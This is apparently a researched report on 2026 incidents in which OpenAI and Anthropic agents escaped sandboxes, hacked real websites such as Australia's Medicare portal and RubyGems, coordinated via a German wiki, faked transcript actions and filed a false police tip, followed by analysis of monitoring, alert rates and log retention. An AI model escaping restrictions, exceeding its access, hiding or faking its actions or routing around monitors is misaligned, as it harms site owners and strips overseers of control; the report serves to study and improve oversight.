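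Five more days passed before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Some of the messages released in November show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Albanese was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly and also described the breach in a speech there, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). The prospect of an international audience may have influenced the date, but the government also had reason to think that three more of its systems might be affected, and five days is not long to prepare for that.

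By then, Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, quotes Albanese calling both the delay and the manner of the notification "unacceptable". Nearly all the criticism was of OpenAI, although the government took nine days to tell the prime minister.

### What the agent read and wrote

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records, other personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Albanese likewise said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The government also had no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network, though its investigation was continuing.

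OpenAI and Albanese seemed to disagree about what the agent had done on the server. OpenAI had said publicly that its model reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese said that the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown, which compared the two accounts on the day of the announcement, treated his claim as an allegation that OpenAI had not corroborated.

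OpenAI had privately corroborated most of the government's account two weeks earlier. Its email to Services Australia, which ABC News later obtained, said that the model had created "a small test file" and read it back. The email also said that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, not just file names. The government's account refers to "files" rather than one test file, but both accounts say that the agent wrote to the server. OpenAI's first public account was narrower than the one it had given the agency.

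A small test file does no damage by itself. Intruders typically write one to find out whether they can write to a server, and in this case the write succeeded. Novaknown is right that the official language was stronger than the known harm justified, because the portal was built to give statistics to the public. A headline about an agent hacking "Medicare" may well have led readers to think their medical records had been accessed. But an outsider who can run commands on a server has serious access regardless of what the server holds, and the harm stayed small partly because this one held little sensitive data.

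The finding on personal data would be firmer if both OpenAI's transcripts of what the agent did and an independent check of the server by Services Australia supported it. A developer's records should not be the only evidence, because METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the July intrusion found that agents had sometimes faked actions in their transcripts. OpenAI offered its evidence to the agency, but the public has not seen the result of the government's forensic work.

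The breach extended beyond Medicare. OpenAI named four bodies whose websites or systems its models had accessed without permission: Services Australia, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). A week later, Information Age put the number of websites at five or more, possibly because one of the bodies had more than one site involved.

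### The apology and the official inquiries

OpenAI apologised on 29 September, Australian time, five days after Albanese's announcement, in its post *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It admitted that it should have handled its response better and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". OpenAI also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

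Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary committee and sent Kwon, who opened with another apology. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, give them regular updates and make sure several parts of a government hear about an incident. It would also monitor the training of new models more closely. The first three changes address the delay after discovery, so only the extra monitoring might shorten the time before discovery, which was the longest stage.

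The Australian government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach, ordered an urgent review of how it responds to cyber incidents involving AI, and began a review of its own computer systems. The taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Whether there was an offence may be hard to settle, because computer-crime laws usually require that someone intended the unauthorised access, and Kwon told the committee that the breach was accidental.

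Neither the taskforce nor the urgent review appears to have published findings by early December. The documents released in November came from a senator's request, not from either inquiry. They are good evidence of when officials learned what, but they are not a technical investigation. On 10 November, the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks.

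### Whether anyone else would have found it

Web servers usually log the requests they receive, so the portal may have recorded the break-in as it happened, but nobody has publicly established whether it did. Services Australia may have had no record to find, or it may have left one unread for twelve weeks even though its security operations centre is staffed around the clock.

The available evidence does not show which of these possibilities is correct. When staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, they established that an intruder could get in, but this does not show that they found traces of one. Albanese's statement that the agent wrote files to the server could equally have come from a forensic examination or from OpenAI's email. At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written, but Kwon was not in a position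 to know what Services Australia's logs contained.

The agency might have learned little even from a well-kept log, because the agent used the public interface, which required no account, and its requests were mixed in with those of ordinary visitors. An alert analyst might have noticed the strange requests and fixed the vulnerability, but would have needed a clue like the server name in Hugging Face's evidence to trace them to an AI agent and then to OpenAI. The agency learned from OpenAI's email that the breach had happened, that an AI agent was responsible and that the agent was OpenAI's.

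A developer's own records are not always the only evidence, since outsiders found traces of attempts on another Australian agency in public web records. Disclosure of the Medicare breach, however, depended on OpenAI, which had to search old runs, recognise this one among billions and decide to write to the victim. Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for AI-related cyber incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome one. A reporting rule would have applied only to the last of those steps, because a developer cannot report a breach it has not found. A rule that applies only after discovery also gives developers no reason to search harder.

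Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", apparently to reassure the committee. If he is right, it is worrying that neither the developer nor the victim is known to have noticed it for weeks. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Knowing how many of them had already noticed something wrong would give a rough measure of how often victims detect such intrusions without the developer's help.

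## Agent activity that outsiders found in public web records

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents posted messages on public wikis, uploaded code to a public software library and sent requests through free web services that publish whatever they fetch. Anyone could have read these records, but hardly anybody looked for them until late August. By early October, several groups of researchers had reconstructed months of agent activity without access to any developer's logs.

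### A message board on a German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on DSE wiki and a few similar sites, nearly all between 24 May and 22 June. DSE wiki is a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki that people had edited only about 20 times in the past decade. The researchers published their findings and data on 4 September.

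After the Hugging Face intrusion, the researchers wondered whether other agents had left traces on the open internet. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that they asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to when it only had permission to read. Its answers included early wikis, and the researchers used a script to look for real examples.

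The agents had to answer a timed series of questions, usually five, by looking up facts online. They found a way around the rule against writing to the internet, then used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their other restrictions. Von Arx and colleagues believe the agents were running inside OpenAI, which would make this a case of internal use. They could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing. They also think these agents were a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

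Agents were easy to tell from people on such a quiet site. Edits rose from about two a year to about 13,000 in the week from 16 June, and the posts discussed time limits and sandboxes. The agents used 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). On a busy wiki, the researchers would have had to separate these posts from those of thousands of real editors.

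It was harder to show whose agents they were. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can choose such a name, and other developers' models sometimes identify themselves as ChatGPT. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, but so do many other companies.

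The wiki's public visitor record provided a better clue. Network addresses that the researchers connect with OpenAI first appeared there on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day. In September, after Reuters had reported the findings, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

### The administrator who deleted the posts

A moderator of the German wiki noticed the activity on 2 June, nine days after the first successful post, and cleaned up what looked like spam. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* incorrectly states that nobody noticed it until late August.

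The agents kept posting as the deletions continued. On 19 June an agent worked out that the administrator was removing pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would stay up longer. NDTV reports that a single moderator was deleting pages by hand and could not keep up.

The administrator had therefore detected the activity, but there is no public sign that anyone outside OpenAI attributed it to AI at the time. The account names may have led the administrator to suspect AI. But junk posts are common on nearly abandoned websites, and the natural response is to delete them. It is also unclear whom the administrator should have told. A complaint to Microsoft about the network addresses might eventually have reached OpenAI, but it would probably have looked like any other spam complaint.

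DSE wiki keeps the text of every edit longer than 64 characters, even after someone deletes the page, so the researchers could rebuild most of what the administrator had removed, though a few pages are permanently lost. On a site that kept no old versions, a more efficient moderator could have deleted all evidence of the incident without knowing what it was.

### Did OpenAI know in June?

Most of the public evidence that OpenAI found the message board in June comes from the visitor records. The first visit was on 21 June, and 33 addresses connected with OpenAI visited on 26 June. That day accounts for 30% of all the activity that Von Arx and colleagues attribute to people at the company. So many addresses in one day look more like colleagues sharing a link than like an automated program, which might have explained a single visit.

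The end of the posting is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that a batch of tests had finished. But the posting stopped only a day after the first visit, and the agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened. If so, the intervention did not stop the behaviour completely, because agents made a final burst of edits on 1 and 2 July.

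Anonymous sources told Reuters, in a report Willison quotes, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion. Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. Willison considers that denial quite narrow because it does not cover when the company knew. "Weeks" before early September could mean August, so the Reuters report does not establish that OpenAI's leaders knew in June.

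If staff did read the wiki on 26 June, people at OpenAI had by then seen agents leaving notes for each other on both the wiki and Artifactory. The responders who advised the next day that the test run could continue may not have known about the wiki.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion by Wijk and colleagues could not resolve this, because the period OpenAI let them examine began four days after the main wiki activity ended. Neither their report nor OpenAI's own, both published in August, mentioned the wiki.

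OpenAI explained its silence by saying that it had handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident but regarded the wiki activity as another example of misalignment, on which it had already published research, according to SiliconANGLE. Misalignment means that a model does something its developer did not intend. OpenAI added that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training or testing. It promised to publish a framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

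The distinction is partly reasonable, because nobody stole anything from DSE wiki. But the agents had bypassed a restriction on writing to the internet, filled a stranger's website with thousands of posts and kept posting while its owner tried to remove them. The owner would have had good reason to want an explanation, whatever OpenAI called the incident. OpenAI did send a report on the wiki to the European Commission, which confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived.

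### What people first took the RubyGems attack for

RubyGems is a public library of code packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May 2026, new accounts flooded it with junk packages, and its maintainers stopped registering new users for four days. They detected the problem quickly, but nobody publicly suggested that an AI developer's agents might have caused it.

RubyGems first reported a DDoS attack, an attempt to overwhelm a website with traffic, and the next day blamed "malicious spam activity" from bot accounts (both notices in IsDown, 2026). Maciej Mensfeld of Mend.io, the company that secures RubyGems, called it a "major malicious attack", and The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew who was behind it. Mend's account, *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, describes thousands of "attacker-controlled accounts". A supply-chain attack plants malicious code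 in software that other people will install.

That explanation did not fit more than 150 of the packages, which the security company Socket found were collecting documents from British local councils. Socket named the campaign GemStuffer, but neither it nor the journalists covering the story could see why anyone would go to such trouble for public documents. The campaign makes more sense if the packages came from agents with a research question to answer and limited access to the web.

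Hundreds of the packages also had "oai" in their names, but a name such as "oaicx2721076" looks like random characters to anyone not thinking about OpenAI. In July, OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, listed that package simply as malicious code.

The wiki report prompted further searches. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to an AI agent and had it search elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. He was also the first to notice that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx set out the case in detail on 11 September in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026).

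The researchers studied the packages themselves, which agents uploaded between 5 May and 18 June. More than 2,000 arrived on 11 and 12 May, and another 83 on 18 June. To show that AI had written the packages, the researchers ran some through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated them 100% AI-generated. This is not strong evidence of an autonomous agent, because human attackers also use AI to write code.

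To link the packages to OpenAI, they pointed to the names, fifteen packages that listed "oai" as their author, and a contact email address containing "openai". They also compared the packages with the wiki posts. The June packages tried to reach 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages targeted different files of a similar kind, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web service that the wiki agents had also used heavily. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this resemblance the most convincing part of the case.

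The resemblance is much stronger for June than for May, because two unrelated groups would be unlikely to pick the same 49 obscure files, whereas anyone can use a popular web service. The case for May, the flood that forced RubyGems to close registrations, therefore relies more on the names, although it would be odd for a human attacker to invent hundreds of them just to frame OpenAI. The size of the attack is also uncertain. Mend counted tens of thousands of packages, far more than Kitts and colleagues did, so the agents may not have been responsible for all of it.

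The security companies were right that the behaviour was hostile, and were mistaken only about who was attacking and why. The agents tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unreported flaw, and Kitts and colleagues do not know whether they succeeded. RubyGems fixed the flaw in July, after others had found it independently. One agent left a comment in its code describing it as a "malicious crawler".

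OpenAI had not told RubyGems that its agents might be involved. Willison points out that, four months later, OpenAI either had still not found the attack in its own logs or had found it and said nothing. After the report came out, OpenAI described the agents' tasks as benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). This is compatible with the researchers' account that agents with harmless tasks chose harmful methods. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 15 September that the company was still investigating.

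### Traces in a scanning service and a web archive

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, looked for agents in places where nobody had complained about them. Its first study used urlquery.net, a free security service that visits any web address a user submits and publishes a report on what it finds. An agent can use such a service to see pages it cannot open itself, and its requests then become public. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) collected about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents.

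People use urlquery.net too, so request volume alone could not identify an agent. Much of the evidence comes from how the requests change when one approach fails. On 6 March, for example, an unidentified requester tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics directly, then through a service that turns web pages into plain text, and finally through a much more elaborate workaround. The same workaround appears in thousands of requests from mid-April onwards. Many of these were for data that the wiki agents were also looking for, and the traffic collapsed on the same day as the posting on the wiki.

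Cable and colleagues grade their evidence as "higher confidence" or "moderate confidence", and are less sure of what they found from November 2025. That month there were bursts of requests for old theme-park statistics and Thai government data. They look like attempts to answer a research question, and some of the same sources reappear in later traffic. But these requests were simpler and did not use the distinctive workaround that connects the March activity with the later activity, so a student with a short script might have sent them. OpenAI could probably settle the question, because its review of old runs goes back to November 2025.

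The study also identified three attempts to hack into websites, all of which appear to have failed. The targets were a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In each case the agents seem to have been looking for ordinary data and turned to hacking when they could not get it. Cable and colleagues link the Data USA and Australian attempts to the wiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing, but make no such direct link for the attempt on the university library.

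OpenAI's confirmation that it ran the wiki agents therefore helps researchers attribute much more than the wiki activity, because they can compare other traces with those the wiki agents left. Each comparison adds some uncertainty, and the details are easy to confuse. For example, Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, wrote that Transluce had connected two of the attempts to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the study had connected them to the wiki agents.

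Transluce found similar activity as late as 16 September. As Kahn and Nolan observe, this was after OpenAI had announced tighter controls on 18 August, so the new controls may not have worked. But the similarity is weaker evidence of agent activity in September than in June, because by September the wiki report had made some of the agents' techniques public and anybody could copy them.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves copies of pages on request. On 17 June, agents used the archive to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. The department later said it had seen no effect on its services.

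The evidence that the requests came from AI agents is unusually specific in this case. The requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of research questions that Google published for testing AI models. The question is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. The requests were for the same school year, measure and states as the question, and there were 200,000 of them, far more than a person would need to find the answer.

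Google wrote the question, but any developer can use it, so the match does not identify the company behind the requests. The link to OpenAI comes from more than 10,000 requests with a tag beginning "oai", 99.6% of which used combinations of search terms that fit the question. Only about one request in twenty has this tag. The rest probably came from the same source, because they arrived on the same day through the same archive.

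The archive also held 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, made on 28 May and 9 June, for Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them were apparently failed hacking attempts. Cable and colleagues consider the tactics and timing consistent with OpenAI's agents, but do not confidently attribute the requests to the company. By 10 September, volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry wiki, but Axios reported that they could not connect most of the new sites with any company.

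### Asymmetric Security's 55 websites

Asymmetric Security, a start-up that investigates computer break-ins, spent 48 hours in late September studying public traces of the same activity. It concluded that agents had accessed data from 55 websites between March and 20 September (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). The sites included those of the FBI's crime statistics service and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

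A site could be listed as "accessed" even if agents had only read its public pages, and most of the data was public. Asymmetric's more serious finding was that agents had reached some staging environments, which are working copies of websites that developers use for testing and do not usually intend the public to see. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) also describes agents searching for exposed configuration files, much as human intruders do before an attack.

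Asymmetric set out to study activity that others had already attributed to OpenAI, and drew on some of the same material, including the archived wiki posts and records from urlquery.net. On the wiki, an agent asked for the Australian health data that other traces show agents trying to retrieve. Asymmetric's conclusions therefore support the earlier studies less than a fully independent investigation would. Smalley noted on 1 October that no outside experts had yet confirmed those conclusions. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating and that much of the activity involved "routine research tasks" using public information.

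Some of the agents' methods left records that were erased or that outsiders could not open. Asymmetric's co-founder Pippa Thompson suggested that the agents may have been covering their tracks. The records may instead have vanished as a side effect of the agents using temporary email inboxes, which often delete their contents. Either way, Majid and colleagues could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data.

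### Why the successful break-ins may be missing

The Transluce studies found no case in which agents had obtained non-public information, but this is weak evidence that no agent did. Users of urlquery.net can make scans private. Failed attempts may also be more likely than successful ones to leave a public trace, because an agent that keeps failing keeps sending requests, while one that finds a direct route into a website no longer needs a public service to reach it.

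The scans Transluce found record failed attempts to hack the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. About two days earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which was not among the three hacking targets in Transluce's study.

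## Claude's false police tip and what developers' monitoring finds

During an internal Anthropic test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects tips for the Philadelphia police about open homicide cases. The form falsely indicated that the sender might have information about one of the murders listed there. Unlike the agents that wrote on wikis, the model left nothing in public for researchers to find. The police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them.

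Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. On a page for submitting tips, an obvious example task is to submit one. The test's design was therefore partly at fault, and a rule against submitting forms on real websites might have prevented the mistake if the model had obeyed it. The model had been publicly available since October 2025, so a customer could have given it a similar job.

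### Why the police had no reason to suspect AI

After hearing from Anthropic, the police searched the website's records and found the tip marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them. The spam marking kept a false lead away from detectives, which made the event a near miss. It also meant that nobody had reason to ask who had sent the tip.

A detective who had read the tip would probably not have suspected AI either. Tip lines invite strangers to write in, and some are mistaken, malicious or confused. The agents on the German wiki were exposed by making about 13,000 edits in a week, but Philadelphia received only one form. Nothing was broken or missing that would have led anyone to check the sender's network address. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have wasted hours on it and concluded that a person had lied to them.

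Detecting and reporting the tip took 81 days, from 18 July to 7 October, though some reports put the delay at about two months. Anthropic found the tip in a retrospective review. Without the date of that discovery, there is no way to tell how much of the delay was in detecting the tip and how much was in reporting it.

The police then helped to make the case public. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) quotes a police sergeant as saying that Anthropic planned to publish a report that Friday, 9 October. Anthropic's report did not name the affected organisations, partly because they had asked not to be named. Without the police statement, the public might have read a much less memorable story about a sensitive form on an unnamed website.

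### What Anthropic searched and what it found

Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The review started with 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs. Anthropic stopped all such evaluations on the first day, and a week later it reported three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems.

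In each case Claude was supposed to attack a simulated target. An outside company had built the test environment and mistakenly left it connected to the internet, though Claude had been told it had no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI (the public library of Python code), that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and that an internal research model attacked other outside systems. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage and hacked 3* that two of the three hacked companies had not noticed.

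A fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in July because its search left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, the evaluator that had also looked into the Hugging Face intrusion. Without METR's request, the January break-in might have stayed unknown for longer.

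Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe.

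The scan found all four known incidents, which is only mildly reassuring. A scan that catches 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7^4), and Anthropic knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan.

"No others as severe" also left room for milder cases, and a month later Anthropic published some. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

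- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

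Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has identified so far as "minimal" and considers them much less serious than the four break-ins. That is plausible for link-shortening and for a tip that went to spam. It is harder to accept for the first group, because those cases involved running commands on a server through a software flaw, as OpenAI's agent did to Australia's Medicare portal. Anthropic named none of the victims and gave few details, to avoid exposing weaknesses in the victims' systems, so outsiders cannot judge how close these cases came to real damage.

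The four break-ins are also hard to judge. Claude had been told that everything was simulated, which is a valid excuse. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even as it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. In its favor, Claude worked alone in all four incidents and never tried to hide what it had done, so a search of its transcripts is more trustworthy than a search of the OpenAI transcripts in which agents had faked some of their actions.

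### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The police tip fits this description poorly, since nothing seems to have blocked the model. The company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. Anthropic found these cases only in a review begun in July, which the same report treats as a sign that the company knew too little about what its models were doing at the time.

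In August, Anthropic had already offered a partial explanation for this kind of behaviour. Models learn to act as agents by practising on large numbers of tasks that reward success. If a task is broken so that only cheating succeeds, the model is rewarded for cheating. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for such problems.

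To see how much this matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own tasks where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that training on broken tasks can make agents reckless, but it does not establish that broken tasks caused the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) claims only that they were probably part of the cause.

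### OpenAI's list, and a case at Meta

OpenAI also began publishing its cases in batches. In early September, after researchers exposed its agents' use of the German wiki, the company acknowledged that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, as Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* reports. Later that month it published six reports of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. By 16 October it had published 19, most about incidents from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

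The 19 published cases are a poor guide to how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. By early October the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, so either some of the published cases affected many organisations or many incidents were left out. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish, and it had at first kept quiet about the wiki.

The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. For METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an AI agent searched public documents for cases of agents misbehaving and found 24 that were described in enough detail to include. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about the testing of new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more incidents that METR could find, so the counts don't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models,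 or that other companies' agents never misbehave.

The Next Web mentions in a single line that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore not the only developers with this problem, but we can't tell from that line whether a monitor, a later search or the victim discovered the hack.

### Live alerts and later searches

Retrospective review uncovered all four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed from its evaluations, as well as the cases in its October report. OpenAI's record is more mixed. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, citing Reuters, reported in July that the review OpenAI began after the Hugging Face intrusion had turned up further cases. There appears to be no public count of how many of the 19 were first detected by a live alert.

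| Event | When it happened | How the developer found it | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Gathering old transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April 2026 | Search of old runs | Up to four months |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | Search of old runs | 54 days at most |
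| Claude's false police tip | 18 July 2026 | Search of old runs | 81 days at most |
| OpenAI agents in OpenAI's own network | July 2026 | Live security alert | Less than a week |

The only live alert in the table concerned the developer's own network, which its security staff were already guarding. Incidents with other victims took weeks or months to discover.

The table probably understates how well live monitoring works. If a monitor stops an agent before it reaches anyone's website, the developer has no victim to notify and little reason to publish the incident. Developers may have stopped hundreds of runs this way without anyone outside knowing. They could settle the question by publishing the number.

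### What a monitor depends on

A monitor can only flag activity it covers. Before July, Anthropic was monitoring its staff's coding agents, and its released models had filters against malicious customers. Its coverage of evaluations was weaker, particularly those run by outside companies. Anthropic watched a few high-risk evaluations live, but for most it checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a hypothetical company samples 5% of its runs and one run contains a break-in, there is a 95% chance that nobody checks that run, however good the monitor is.

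Monitoring only the hacking tests would not be enough. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI's August report described agents that cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude sent its false tip while practising ordinary web browsing.

Other organisations may also run the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's cybersecurity testing. In that case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor them continuously.

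Retrospective review depends on how long a company keeps its logs. Anthropic could find the January break-in in August because it still had the transcript. If it had deleted transcripts after 90 days, this one would have been gone by early May, before anyone was looking. Keeping all logs is expensive, and companies have good reasons to delete the private information they can contain. But some of the failures of 2026 were found only after half a year or more, and would never have been found if the logs had been kept for only a short time.

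Detection depends just as much on what triggers an alert. In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, to monitor its evaluations in real time. It looks for models that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly get onto the internet. It would probably have missed the false police tip, because Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be on the web, where filling in a form is ordinary. To catch the tip, a monitor would need information showing that this form should not be submitted or that what the model wrote on it was untrue.

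In its guidance for outside testers, Anthropic asks them to tell the monitor what the exercise permits, so that the monitor can compare each action with those rules. A monitor given a rule such as "do not submit forms to public authorities" could flag the tip. But someone has to think of the rule beforehand, and the person who set up a test on random web pages may not have considered a murder tip line.

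Then someone has to read the alert and believe it. When Anthropic's automated checks flagged faulty practice tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in training too long. Those reviewers were judging tasks rather than live misconduct, but people who review misconduct alerts face the same temptation to dismiss them. Whoever reads the alert also needs the authority to stop a run and the willingness to use it, which were missing at OpenAI in June, when staff let a test continue after a correct alert.

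### One real alert in a thousand

Reviewers dismiss alerts partly because most alerts really are false. Suppose a developer runs its agents a billion times and 100 of those runs contain a serious failure. Its monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the harmless runs, or one in ten thousand. These numbers are invented, and the monitor sounds excellent. It produces

- real alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
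- false alerts: 999,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 100,000.

Only 90 of the 100,090 alerts, or about 0.09%, would be real. A reviewer would have to read about 1,100 alerts, on average, to find one serious failure, and would probably start to skim after a few hundred harmless ones in a row.

Failures are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless runs produces far more false alerts than real ones. A more sensitive monitor does not solve this. If the developer adjusts it to catch 99% of failures, and it then flags 0.1% of harmless runs, it catches nine more failures but produces 900,000 more false alerts, or 100,000 for each additional failure caught.

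The usual remedy is a second, slower filter. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real failures it receives and only 1% of the false alarms, and a person needs ten minutes to check each remaining alert.

| | First filter only | Both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 90 | 81 |
| Failures missed | 10 | 19 |
| False alerts | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Chance that an alert is real | 0.09% | 7.5% |
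| Hours of human checking | About 16,700 | About 180 |

Human review time falls from more than eight years of one person's work to between four and five weeks. About one in 13 alerts is a real failure, which gives the reviewer a reason to stay attentive. But the developer misses 19 failures instead of 10, and has to pay for the second filter to read 100,000 transcripts, some of which may be very long.

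The example assumes that the two filters make different mistakes. If the second is an AI model similar to the first, it may flag some of the same harmless runs. If it removed only half of the false alarms, 50,000 would remain, and the developer would still have missed the nine failures.

Anthropic's search in August and September had the same two stages, but its first stage was far less selective. It flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%, about 190 times the false-alarm rate in the example. At ten minutes each, people would have needed more than 750 working years to read them. Such a broad first stage was practical only because Claude read the flagged transcripts and nobody needed the answer within seconds. This also meant that Claude was judging the behaviour of other Claude models. The METR and Redwood Research investigators had seen AI reviewers at OpenAI adopt the viewpoint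 of the agents they were reading about.

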